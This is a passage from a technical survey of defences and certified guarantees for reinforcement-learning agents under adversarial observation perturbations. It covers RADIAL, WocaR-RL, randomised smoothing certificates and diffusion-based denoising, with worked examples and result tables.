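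They also tested whether the protection carries over to unfamiliar levels, by training agents on 200 levels of games from ProcGen, which generates new levels automatically. On the full range of levels in FruitBot, an ordinary PPO agent's return fell from 26.1 without an attack to 8.5 under an attack of size 5/255, while the RADIAL agent's fell from 26.1 to 25.8. In Jumper, the return without an attack on the training levels was lower with RADIAL (6.6) than without it (8.7).

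The first published tests on the robots used only MAD, a much easier test than the learned adversaries of later studies. With a budget of 0.075, the Walker2d agents scored 4,475 with RADIAL, 3,264 with SA-PPO and 1,283 with no defence. In HalfCheetah, the undefended agent did best at that budget, scoring 5,179 against RADIAL's 4,480, and fell behind only when the budget doubled.

### Preferring safer situations

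A steady policy can still lead the agent into places where any error is disastrous. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of an agent with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are fine without an attack, but near the bomb even a slight deviation can be fatal. A penalty on changes in output does not steer the agent to the other route.

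Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), estimates how much return the agent would keep under the worst attack. It has three parts:

1. A second critic, Q_wc, learns the return after taking an action if the strongest attacks follow. Its training target is r + γ min_(a′) Q_wc(s′, a′), where a′ ranges over the actions an attacker could force in the next state s′.
2. An extra policy loss, −Σ_a π(a | s) Q_wc(s, a), makes actions with a high worst-case value more likely.
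3. A smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's gets a larger weight in states where a wrong action could do more harm.

The first part is close to the equation for the strongest attacker, except that it takes the minimum over forced actions instead of false observations. The method uses output bounds to determine which actions an attacker could force. These bounds may include some actions that no attacker could bring about, which makes the estimate pessimistic. For a robot's torques, the method searches the permitted range with 50 gradient steps.

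Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route past the bomb is worth 10 without an attack and −50 under the worst attack, while the longer route is worth 9 and 8 respectively. With ordinary training, the agent takes the route past the bomb. If training adds the worst-case value with a weight of only 0.1, the totals become 5 and 9.8, and the agent takes the longer route.

WocaR-RL learns all this from ordinary episodes. Liang and colleagues report that their Walker2d agent earned 20% more reward than the PA-ATLA agent under the strongest attack, with about half the training steps and half the running time. Their agent walked with its body lowered, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which they suggest may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

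Learning from unattacked episodes also has a drawback. An attack can push a robot into postures that it never reaches on its own, so the second critic has no training data for them. Its estimates for these postures are guesses based on more ordinary ones, even though these are the situations where accuracy matters most.

### Re-weighting old episodes

In their 2026 paper on adversarial importance sampling, Andam and colleagues present Advis, which estimates the return under attack directly from the episodes PPO has already recorded, without the second critic. Importance sampling is a standard way to use one policy's episodes to estimate how another policy would perform. An episode that the new policy would produce half as often as the old one counts half as much.

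Advis gives each episode the weight

[π_wc(a_0 | s_0) / π_old(a_0 | s_0)] × [π_wc(a_1 | s_1) / π_old(a_1 | s_1)] × …

where π_old is the policy that recorded the episode and π_wc is the worst-case probability from RADIAL. If the ratios over three steps are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.1, the weight is 0.44, and a return of 100 counts as 44. Averaging the weighted returns gives an estimate of the return under attack. Andam and colleagues propose three ways to train on it: raise the estimate, reduce its squared difference from the natural return, or penalise it only when it is below the natural return.

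Long episodes make the weights unstable. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 0.00003, while a ratio of 1.1 gives nearly 14,000. Advis therefore works with short stretches of each episode, uses lower-variance estimators and limits extreme weights. It also starts with a small budget and gradually increases it, so that the worst-case policy never differs too much from the current one.

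The worst-case probabilities are approximate because RADIAL's formula uses the most harmful centre for each recorded torque separately. A real attacker must choose a false observation before the agent draws its torque, so one centre applies to every torque the agent might draw. Advis is therefore pessimistic at each step. Like WocaR-RL, Advis also has no data from situations that only an attack would produce. Even so, Andam and colleagues report that it was the most robust method in their comparison on simulated robots.

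### One gap behind the penalties

SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR-RL came from different arguments, but in their paper on constrained training, Andam and colleagues show that all three penalties appear in upper bounds on the same gap: the natural return minus the return under the strongest attack. With D̄ for the average total variation distance over visited states, the bounds are:

| Method | The gap is at most |
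|---|---|
| SA-PPO | C · D̄ |
| RADIAL | −A_attacked/(1 − γ) + C_A · D̄ |
| WocaR-RL | −A_worst/(1 − γ) + 2C · D̄ |

A_attacked is the average advantage of the actions the agent takes under attack. It is usually negative, which makes the first term positive. This term measures the damage as if the attack changed the agent's actions but not the states it visits. The second term accounts for the change in states, and its constant C_A is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage.

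A_worst is the average advantage of the agent's normal actions, calculated with worst-case values. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, A_worst/(1 − γ) equals the gap itself. The WocaR-RL bound therefore amounts to

gap ≤ −gap + 2C · D̄

which is the SA-PPO bound rearranged. It gives a reason to add the SA penalty to WocaR-RL, but no evidence that WocaR-RL's own loss narrows the gap.

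The SA penalty appears in all three bounds, so combining it with the other methods should help. In tests on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, adding it to RADIAL or WocaR-RL raised the return under every type of attack.

The same paper also offers a way to choose the weight λ. Earlier methods fix it before training, usually after trying several values. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on the gap, such as 20% of the current natural return, and adjust λ as training proceeds:

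λ ← max(0, λ + step size × [estimated bound − allowed gap])

If the bound exceeds the limit, λ rises and training puts more emphasis on robustness; if it is below the limit, λ falls. The method first rescales the penalty's gradient to the same size as the gradient for the return, so that the large constants don't overwhelm the ordinary loss.

The table gives the lowest average return across three kinds of learned attack, with thousands of attackers per agent. The RADIAL columns include the SA penalty.

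| Task | SA, fixed weight | SA, self-adjusting | RADIAL, fixed weight | RADIAL, self-adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 4,802 | 4,614 | 3,728 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 1,074 | 1,054 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 3,866 | 3,977 | 4,644 |

The self-adjusting weight did better in four of the six comparisons, with the largest gain for SA in Walker2d. It added 19 minutes to SA training and 29 minutes to RADIAL training, which otherwise took between two and three hours. The figures describe the most robust agent found for each method, so a typical training run might do worse.

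The method also replaces one setting with another. A limit of 20% gave the most consistent results under Robust Sarsa. With a limit of 10%, the RADIAL version earned 888 in HalfCheetah instead of 4,680. With a limit of 50%, the SA version earned 1,679 in Walker2d instead of 4,564.

These percentages shouldn't be taken literally, because the constant in the bound is so large. For an agent that earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99, the natural return is 100, so a 20% limit allows a gap of 20. Keeping the bound C · D̄ at or below 20 requires D̄ to be no more than 0.001. The agent's actual gap could be well under 20 while λ keeps rising because the bound is still above 20.

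### Does robustness have to cost natural return?

Adjusting the penalty's weight makes sense only if robustness and natural return compete. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that they don't compete if the best action in every state stays the same for all observations within the attack budget, because the ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy under attack.

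They also proved that a small average error in the Q-values is not enough to make an agent robust. Suppose a task's state is a single number between 0 and 1, and an attacker can shift the number the agent sees by up to 0.01. Suppose also that the network ranks the wrong action first only in intervals 0.0001 wide, spaced 0.01 apart. These intervals cover 1% of the range, so the agent rarely encounters one without an attacker, but an attacker can always make it see a state inside one. Making the intervals narrower reduces the average error without making the agent safer.

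A limit on the largest error rules this out. If every Q-value is within 0.1 of the truth, the best action still ranks first wherever it leads by more than 0.2. In the example Li and colleagues analyse, the only states still vulnerable are then close to the point where the best action changes.

Their method, the consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network (CAR-DQN), therefore tries to reduce the largest Bellman error. It can't check every state, and it has no data on what would follow from states the agent has not visited. So for each recorded step, it looks for the observation within the budget whose Q-value is furthest from the training target and reduces that error. Li and colleagues report that CAR-DQN performed among the best methods on several benchmarks, and in 2025 they extended the approach to PPO.

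The assumption can't hold exactly in a task whose states and Q-values vary continuously. If "left" is best in one state and "right" in another, then somewhere between them the two actions tie, and near the tie a tiny perturbation changes which is best. Atari games may have no screens near a tie, but a robot's posture changes continuously, so the robot can pass through ties. One wrong choice near a tie reduces the expected reward only slightly, but an attacker may be able to force many such choices.

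The Atari results for RADIAL-DQN support the claim at a budget of 1/255. Without an attack, RADIAL-DQN scored at least as high as the undefended agent in Pong, BankHeist and RoadRunner, and only 0.7 points lower in Freeway. In HalfCheetah, also without an attack, the undefended agent scored 5,566, compared with 4,724 for RADIAL and 4,175 for SA-PPO. Penalties based on loose output bounds can restrict a policy more than robustness requires, so these lower scores don't refute the claim.

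## What can be proved about an agent under attack?

A certificate is a proof about an agent that holds for every attacker within the budget, including attackers nobody has tried.

An action certificate proves that the agent will take the same action in a particular state, however the attacker alters the observation. A return certificate proves that the return of a whole episode will stay above some level. The return matters more, but action certificates came first because researchers could borrow them from work on image classifiers.

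### Certifying single actions

The output bounds used in regularised training also provide action certificates. If the lower bound on the preferred action's Q-value is above the upper bound for every other action, no attacker within the budget can change the choice. In the two-input network from the previous section, interval propagation proves this for budgets up to about 0.083. The action is actually safe up to 0.125, so a failed proof doesn't mean that a successful attack exists.

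The action certification rate is the share of time steps at which the proof succeeds. In a deterministic game, a rate of 100% also means that the attacker can't change the return, because the agent takes the same actions and the episode runs as it would have without an attack.

A single uncertified step removes that guarantee. The attacker may be able to force a different action there, leading the agent to states off the original path, which the proofs for later steps don't cover. Recovering a guarantee would require checking every path the attacker could force. With two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps, there are more than a million paths, and the new paths have uncertified steps of their own.

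The rate also counts every step equally, although a wrong move matters far more at some steps than at others. An agent with a rate of 95% could be safe, or it could lose every point in the other 5% of steps.

In a deterministic game, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, which would make it perfectly robust to input changes but useless anywhere else. Kumar and colleagues rule this out by using versions of the Atari games that add randomness to the agent's moves. But the agent can then follow many paths even without an attacker, so a rate of 100% on one recorded episode no longer guarantees the agent's return in the next.

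CARRL, a method by Björn Lütjens, Michael Everett and Jonathan How, uses output bounds to choose actions. The true state must lie within the budget of what the agent observes, so for each action the agent computes a guaranteed lower limit on the Q-value over all those possible states. It then picks the action with the highest lower limit. Suppose a car's Q-value is 10 for swerving left, with a lower limit of −5, and 8 for swerving right, with a lower limit of 7. A CARRL agent would swerve right, whereas an ordinary DQN agent would swerve left.

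Kumar and colleagues object that CARRL guarantees a lower limit on the network's estimate of the Q-value, not on the reward the agent earns. If the network's estimate for a state is wrong, the lower limit is wrong too. Even a correct Q-value is not a lower limit on the return if the attacks continue.

### Smoothing the Q-values with noise

Output bounds tend to be loose for large networks, and in *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) consider CARRL suitable only for tasks with few inputs. They used randomised smoothing, which doesn't require analysing the network's internals. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds fresh random noise from a bell curve to each, and averages the network's outputs. If an attacker shifts the observation slightly, most of the noisy copies could equally have come from the original, so the average can't change much, whatever the network is like.

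Let Q̃ be the averaged Q-value and σ the standard deviation of the noise, which will be called the noise level. The agent takes the action a_1 with the highest average, and a_2 is the runner-up. Its choice stays the same under every perturbation with an l_2 norm below the certified radius:

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q_1) − Φ⁻¹(q_2)]

Here q_1 and q_2 are the averages for a_1 and a_2, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is 0.90, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28.

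The certified radius depends heavily on the range used to rescale the Q-values. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example with average Q-values of 3 and −3, a noise level of 0.1 and 100 noisy copies. The radius is 0.007 if Q-values can range from −10 to 10, but 0.086 if they can range only from −3.5 to 3.5. Nobody knows the true range of a network's outputs, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a sample of states. Sun and colleagues argue that too narrow an estimate makes the radius too large. However, CROP also clips every output to the estimated range. If the agent acts on the clipped values, the range is correct by construction, and a poor estimate makes the agent's choices worse instead.

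More noise increases the σ in the formula but narrows the gap between the two averages, so the best noise level depends on the game. Wu and colleagues computed certificates for agents from nine training methods. In Freeway, the agents tolerated noise levels as high as 1.0 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and RADIAL had the largest radii. In Pong, noise between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all methods, and SA-DQN trained with output bounds did best. The radius in Pong also rose and fell regularly during the episode, which suggests that training could focus on the states where the radius is small.

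### From actions to returns

CROP contains two ways to certify a return. One searches through the action changes an attacker could cause:

1. For each state, compute the budget at which the attacker could force the second-best action, then the third-best, and so on.
2. Choose a budget and follow every action that is possible within it, which produces a branching tree of episodes.
3. Take the lowest return in the tree as the certificate.
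4. Raise the budget to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and extend the tree.

The search works only in a deterministic game, and the tree can grow exponentially, although Wu and colleagues prune it and reuse results for states they have already explored. The certified return is a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the return under any attack is an upper bound, so if the two are equal, the certificate is exact, even if the attack is weak. The certified return equalled the return under PGD over a wide range of budgets. In Pong, though, the search gave useful certificates only for small budgets and low noise. Some agents with equal returns under PGD also had very different certificates.

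The other approach, global smoothing, treats the whole episode as one function. Its input is the list of all the perturbations, and its output is the return. The agent adds noise to every observation, and the researchers play many episodes to see how its returns vary. If the attacker may use up to ε at each of H steps, the l_2 total is at most ε√H. One version of the method bounds the average return:

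average under attack ≥ average without attack − 0.80 × (highest return − lowest return) × ε√H/σ

In Pong, where returns range from −21 to 21, a total attack budget of half the noise level lowers this guarantee by about 17 points. A noisy agent that averages 20 without an attack then has a guaranteed average of only about 3.

The other version bounds a percentile and is much tighter. With the same total budget, the median return under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the returns without an attack. With a budget equal to the noise level, it is at least the 16th percentile.

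### When the attacker reacts to the noise

The usual smoothing proof covers an attacker who chooses all the perturbations in advance, but a real attacker can watch the agent and adapt. Kumar and colleagues use a two-step episode to show why the proof fails against such an attacker.

For a single image, an attack moves the centre of the bell curve without changing its shape, and the certificate follows from how much the old and new curves overlap. In the two-step episode, the agent's first action can reveal something about the noise it added to its first observation. The attacker might then push the second observation one way if that noise was positive and the other way if it was negative. Across many episodes, this moves the two halves of the bell curve in different directions, so the formula for a simple shift doesn't apply to the pairs of noisy observations.

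Their repair shows that adapting doesn't make the worst case any worse:

1. If an attacker makes random choices, some particular set of choices does at least as much harm as the average. It is therefore enough to consider attackers who follow a fixed rule.
2. An attacker who has budget left at the last step can use all of it there without weakening the worst case.
3. Once everything before a given step is fixed, the attacker's perturbation at that step is fixed too, and the noise is again an ordinary bell curve. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of the perturbation matters. One perturbation of length 5 can therefore replace perturbations of lengths 3 and 4 at two successive steps, since 3² + 4² = 5².
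4. Repeating this from the end of the episode backwards moves the whole budget into a single number in the first observation. That is a simple shift, and the usual formula applies to it.

The result covers any outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as winning. If the noisy agent wins with probability p when nobody attacks, then with a total l_2 budget of B,

probability of winning under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

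For an agent that wins 90% of episodes, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. A budget of half the noise level lowers this to 0.78, so the guaranteed share of wins is Φ(0.78), or 78%. A budget equal to the noise level lowers it to 0.28, which guarantees 61%. The table shows the guaranteed share for other agents and budgets.

| Wins without attack | B = σ/2 | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |
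| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 70% | 51% | 32% | 7% |

This is the same calculation as CROP's percentile bound, so the proof extends that bound to adaptive attackers. The guarantee holds even if individual actions change during the episode.

For games with more than two outcomes, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of reaching each possible score. Suppose an agent scores at least one point in 99% of episodes, at least two in 90% and three in 70%. Its average score is 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.70 = 2.59. If the attacker's budget is half the noise level, the table gives lower bounds of 0.97, 0.78 and 0.51 for these probabilities, so the average score under attack is at least 2.26.

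Nobody can improve the formula without assumptions about the game, because a one-step game constructed by Kumar and colleagues reaches the bound exactly. In that game, the agent wins if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold, and the attacker uses the whole budget on that number. Few real games are so fragile, which is one reason a certificate can be far below what an agent actually achieves.

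They tested the method on one-round Pong, which ends after a single point and usually lasts about 100 steps, and on three other tasks. The agents both trained and acted with noise. In Pong and in Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, the noisy agents' guaranteed return was higher than the measured return of undefended agents under attack. The attacker saved its budget for steps where it could force an action with a much lower Q-value.

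The same kind of attack had little success against the noisy agents, whose returns stayed well above the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the guarantee was too pessimistic or the attack too weak. The attacker can plan only for the average effect of the noise, while the agent acts on one random draw that the attacker can't predict.

In the full game of Pong, the certificate was no longer useful. The formula allows for one early perturbation ruining every later round, although each round of Pong is nearly independent of the one before. To affect 21 rounds equally, an attacker needs √21, or about 4.6, times the total budget for one round, but the agent can't tolerate 4.6 times as much noise.

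### How large are the certified budgets?

A total l_2 budget is hard to compare with the usual limit of 1/255 per pixel. An Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values. Changing each by 1/255 gives an l_2 norm of

√7,056 × 1/255 = 84/255 ≈ 0.33

and doing so for 1,000 frames gives a total of 0.33 × √1,000, or about 10.4. For the attacker's budget to equal the noise level, the noise would need a standard deviation of 10.4 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No agent could see anything through it. With a noise level of 0.1, the budget is 104 times the noise level, and the guaranteed share of wins is effectively zero.

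Published certificates cover much smaller budgets than the usual l_infinity attacks use. The table compares the largest budgets for which Sun and colleagues list certified returns with the totals for those attacks over episodes of the same length.

| Task | Steps | Usual attack, l_2 per step | Usual attack, l_2 total | Largest certified total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 2,500 | 0.33 | 16.5 | 0.25 |
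| Walker2d | 1,000 | 0.21 | 6.5 | 0.32 |

The total input change certified for a whole Atari episode is smaller than the change an attacker usually makes to a single frame. Spread evenly over every pixel of every frame, it would alter each pixel by about a sixtieth of one grey level.

Part of the difference comes from converting between norms. An attacker with an l_2 total of 10.4 could spread it evenly or turn 108 pixels from black to white. A certificate for that total would have to cover attacks like the one by Qu and colleagues on Breakout, which ruined a DQN agent's score by changing one pixel in about six frames. That attack's l_2 total was at most √6, or about 2.4. The usual l_infinity attacker can't change single pixels that much, so an l_2 certificate large enough to cover that attacker also has to cover much more dangerous attackers.

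### Other norms and aversion to risk

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate calculation for each score with a single optimisation. An attacker with a limited budget can change the probability distribution of the noisy agent's episodes only by a limited amount. ReCePS finds the lowest average return among all distributions within that limit. There are infinitely many such distributions, but the problem reduces to an equivalent one with two unknowns, which standard software solves in a fraction of a second.

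ReCePS produced higher guarantees than Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing, especially in Freeway and for larger budgets, but the advantage shrank as the noise increased. Since the policy smoothing formula is the best possible without assumptions about the game, the improvement probably comes from differences in how the two methods handle sampling error and group the scores.

Changing the measure of distance lets ReCePS handle other kinds of budget. For an l_1 total of ε, it uses the total variation distance, which is at most

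2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) prove this version in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. The expression printed in the ReCePS paper differs slightly. When ε equals the noise level, the distance is at most 0.38, so an agent that wins 90% of episodes without an attack still wins at least 52% under attack.

The l_2 formula gives a better guarantee against an attacker with an l_1 total of σ. A perturbation's l_2 norm is never larger than its l_1 norm, so this attacker also stays within an l_2 total of σ, and the 61% guarantee from the previous table applies. ReCePS can also certify against an attacker who directly changes a limited number of the agent's actions, which policy smoothing doesn't cover.

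All these certificates concern an average or a percentile. Someone running a dangerous machine may prefer a slightly lower average return if it comes with fewer disasters. Li and colleagues extended ReCePS in September 2026 to certify the quantity

(1/β) ln E[exp(β R)]

where R is the return, E is the average over episodes and β is negative. For values of β near zero, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variation more heavily. With β = −1, a policy that always earns 1 has a value of 1. A policy that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same average but a value of only 0.57.

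Li and colleagues simplify the proof by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the first state. The theorem behind policy smoothing supports this assumption for l_1 and l_2 budgets, but the paper's general definition also includes norms such as l_4, for which the assumption would be unsafe. With an l_4 total of 1, an attacker could change one number by 1, or change one number at each of 100 steps by about 0.32. The second attack has an l_2 total of about 3.2, more than three times that of the first.

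Their experiments also varied β during training. Policies trained with some aversion to risk generally had higher certified returns than ordinary policies, even when the certificate was for the plain average return. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the certificates improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and worsened at −0.8.

A simpler task, deciding when to repair a machine, suggests why. Wear is measured from 0 to 10, and a repair costs 2 before the machine reaches the last stage and 5 afterward. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse policy uses a lower threshold. An attacker who makes the machine look healthier than it is then finds it harder to delay the repair until it is too late. If the threshold is too low, though, the agent wastes money on repairs.

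The benefit in Lunar Lander was clearest for large budgets, which ran up to 1, or 20 times the noise level of 0.05. At that ratio, the attacker can shift nearly all the probability to the worst episodes, so the certificates probably reflect little more than each policy's lowest returns.

### What the noise costs

A certificate covers the noisy agent, which may play much worse than the original. Sun and colleagues added noise to several agents that had not trained with it. In Pong, with a noise level of 0.1 and no attack, the return fell from 21 to −20.8 for the ordinary DQN agent and to −21 for RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN. A guarantee for these agents has no practical value because they lose nearly every point even when nobody attacks them.

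The comparison puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage, because the noise level of 0.1 is several times what Wu and colleagues recommend for Pong, and Kumar and colleagues did train their agents with noise. But it shows that certifying a larger budget requires an agent that can tolerate more noise.

S-DQN, from Sun and colleagues, keeps the original Q-network unchanged and adds a second network that removes noise from the image before it reaches the Q-network. This denoiser learns both to restore the clean image and to produce images for which the Q-network gives accurate Q-values. Training took about 12 hours, less than RADIAL-DQN or SA-DQN needed on the same hardware.

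When it plays, S-DQN makes 100 noisy copies of each observation, denoises them and picks the best action for each copy. It then takes the action picked most often. The share of copies for which an action is picked is between 0 and 1, so the certified radius no longer depends on the range of the Q-values. With a noise level of 0.1 and an allowance for sampling error, the largest radius that 100 copies can certify is 0.116, when the same action is picked for all of them. In Freeway, S-DQN built on a RADIAL agent had an average radius of 0.113, which is close to that limit but only about a third of the l_2 norm of a 1/255 change to every pixel.

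The table shows results for S-DQN built on an ordinary DQN agent. The attacks use an l_infinity budget per pixel, and the certificates use an l_2 budget per step.

| | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DQN without noise | 21 | 34 | 48,320 |
| DQN with noise | −20.8 | 22.2 | 29,640 |
| S-DQN, no attack | 20.4 | 34 | 47,480 |
| S-DQN, attack of 0.01 | 21 | 33 | 23,320 |
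| S-DQN, attack of 0.05 | 18.4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| S-DQN, certified for 0.001 | 18 | 31 | 32,215 |
| S-DQN, certified for 0.005 | 14 | 28 | 18,001 |

The denoiser recovers nearly all of the natural return. The certified return in RoadRunner for a budget of 0.001 is higher than the return under an attack of 0.01. These results are consistent because an attack of 0.01 on every pixel has an l_2 norm of 0.84 per frame, which is 840 times the certified budget.

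These certificates have two weaknesses. First, they apply to a version of S-DQN that acts on one noisy copy per step, while the attacks target the version with 100 votes. Second, the certified return of 18,001 in RoadRunner is based on too few episodes. The total budget there is 0.25, or five times the noise level. If the certificate is for the median return, as in CROP, it depends on the noisy agent's return in its worst episode out of about 3.5 million, and Sun and colleagues sampled 1,000. For Pong, where the budget is 2.5 times the noise level, it depends on the worst episode out of about 160.

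The attacks in the table use a version of PGD that adds noise before each gradient step to account for the noise the agent will add. Ordinary PGD makes these agents look more robust than they are. With a budget of 0.05, the S-DQN agent scored 32 in Freeway and 17,740 in RoadRunner under ordinary PGD, but 6.6 and 0 under the adapted version.

For robots, Sun and colleagues' S-PPO method trains PPO agents with noise from the start. The agent sets each torque to the median of its outputs for noisy copies of the observation, because a few extreme outputs hardly affect a median. An attacker can always shift a torque slightly, so the action certificate gives a range for each torque. If the attacker's l_2 budget is half the noise level, the median under attack stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the torques without an attack.

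In Walker2d, S-PPO combined with the SA-PPO penalty earned a return of 4,566 without an attack and at least 4,026 under four attacks with an l_infinity budget of 0.075. Neither method was enough alone. Under the same attacks, the return fell to 718 for SA-PPO without noise and to 944 for S-PPO without the penalty. The combination also had a certified return of 4,420 for an l_2 budget of 0.01 per step, which is about a thirtieth of the l_2 norm of the attacks. S-PPO with adversarial training had a higher certified return of 4,781 for a budget of 0.002, but only 1,746 for 0.01.

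The methods also differ in how much sampling they require. ReCePS uses 1,000 episodes to solve its optimisation and 10,000 more to compute the guarantee.

| Method | Noisy copies per action | Episodes per return certificate |
|---|---|---|
| CROP, action certificates | 10,000 | – |
| Policy smoothing | 1 | 10,000 |
| ReCePS | 1 | 11,000 |
| S-DQN | 100 when playing, 1 for the certificate | 1,000 |

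Running a network 10,000 times for every action is too slow for most real-time uses. Policy smoothing does its repeated runs before deployment instead. On one graphics card, 10,000 episodes took a little over an hour for one-round Pong and 11 to 13 hours for the full game. Collecting 10,000 eight-second episodes on a real robot would take about 22 hours of continuous operation for each noise level, not counting the time to pick the robot up after falls.

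## Can the agent notice or undo an attack while it runs?

An attacker can falsify an observation, but the true state still follows from the previous state and the agent's last action. In Pong, the ball can't jump across the screen between two frames, and the paddle goes where the agent moved it. A false observation may therefore conflict with earlier observations and actions. Agents with memory can learn to use such conflicts when they are trained adversarially. The defences in this section look for them with a separate model or a fixed rule, and several don't change the trained policy.

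### Comparing the screen with a prediction

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame of an Atari game from earlier frames and the agent's actions. Their defence runs the policy on both the observed frame x and the predicted frame x̂, then compares the action probabilities:

D = Σ_a |π(a | x) − π(a | x̂)|

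If D exceeds a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the observed one. Suppose the policy gives "up", "stay" and "down" probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 on the observed frame, but 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 on the predicted one. D, the sum of the absolute differences, is then 1.76, close to its maximum of 2. The attacker may also have altered the earlier frames, but Lin and colleagues expected this to matter little because the perturbations target the policy, not the predictor.

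Tests of visual foresight used DQN agents in five games and three gradient attacks with a budget of 0.003. The method compared well with three detectors that examine one image at a time, and agents kept playing well even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the frames. In Pong, a less accurate predictor made detection worse.

The detection test perturbed half of all time steps, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be against a rare attack. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attacked time steps and 5% of clean ones. About 95% of its alarms are correct if the attacker perturbs half the time steps, but only about 15% are correct if the attacker perturbs 1% of them.

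Tekgul and Marchal later tested visual foresight against universal perturbations, which the attacker computes once and adds to every frame. The table shows the returns of defended DQN agents under a perturbation budget of 0.01.

| Attack | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 32.0 |
| FGSM | 21 | 32.6 |
| UAP-S | 0.7 | 22.9 |
| UAP-O | 0.4 | 25.8 |
| Averaged gradient, computed beforehand | −21 | 20.9 |

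The defence completely cancelled the effect of FGSM, but the defended agent lost every point in Pong under the averaged-gradient attack. This may be because the predictor replaces only the newest of the four frames the policy reads. A universal perturbation is also present in the three older frames, which both the policy and the predictor use.

Tekgul and Marchal proposed AD³, a detector that monitors the agent's actions rather than its input images. It learns how often each action follows each other action from 12 normal episodes, then raises an alarm if the current episode's pattern stays too far from the learned one. AD³ detected all five attacks on all three Pong agents without a false alarm. It was less reliable in Breakout, where an attacked agent often loses before the detector has recorded enough actions.

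Detecting an attack helps only if the agent can respond to it. In Pong, the agent could suspend the game before losing, but a walking robot can't pause while it is falling. AD³ skips the first 400 steps in Pong and is designed for continuous attacks. The one-pixel attack by Qu and colleagues on Breakout probably altered too few frames to change the action statistics much.

### Cleaning the observation

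A denoiser tries to restore every observation, whether or not anyone has attacked it. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) combines this with detection. More recent denoisers use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, the program adds noise to clean observations in small steps:

x_i = √(1 − β_i) · x_(i−1) + √β_i · noise

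where β_i sets the amount of noise at step i. The network learns to reverse these steps. To clean an attacked observation, the agent starts from that observation instead of pure noise and runs some of the reverse steps.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) explains why this suits Atari games. In Pong, the pixels of a white bar always have a grey value of 236 out of 255. An attack with a budget of 15/255 can change them to other values between 221 and 251, which never appear there in a real game. A model trained on real frames tends to change them back.

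The defense generated four cleaned versions of each frame, and the agent chose the action whose lowest Q-value across them was highest. The table gives average returns over ten episodes, with PA-AD using a budget of 15/255. The fast version uses a diffusion model compressed to need fewer steps.

| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, PA-AD | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, PA-AD | Frames per second in Pong |
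|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −21 | 34 | 0 | – |
| SA-DQN | 21 | −20 | 30 | 0 | 502 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21 | −19 | 33.4 | 21.6 | – |
| Diffusion, standard | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 6.6 |
| Diffusion, fast | 20.8 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 93 |

RADIAL's result in Freeway is less impressive than it looks, since an agent that always moves forward earns about 21 there. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN had also trained for a budget of only 1/255, though so had Sun and Zheng's own agents. Sun and Zheng describe their method as independent of the attacker's budget, but they gave the standard version 30 cleaning steps at 15/255 and 10 at smaller budgets, and in Pong they adjusted the fast version's settings for each attack. They found that extra steps took more time but didn't lower the return.

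Cleaning provided nearly all the protection in Pong. An ordinary DQN agent with a single cleaned frame scored 18.8 under PA-AD, while the worst-case rule without cleaning scored −21. But the standard version is too slow for live play, because an Atari agent typically chooses 15 actions per second.

DMBP, a diffusion-based predictor from 2024, is a similar method for agents that learn from recorded data. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes it as robust to random noise, the MAD attack and an attack that minimises the Q-value. The user must set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and size of noise, which is difficult if the attacker chooses both. The SHIFT attack in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defeats such defences by changing the content of the image.

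### Keeping track of where the agent could be

Cleaning observations helps little when the false observation is a normal one. If an attacker reports coordinates half a metre from a robot's true position, the numbers don't look wrong. The agent can still use its history to rule out some positions.

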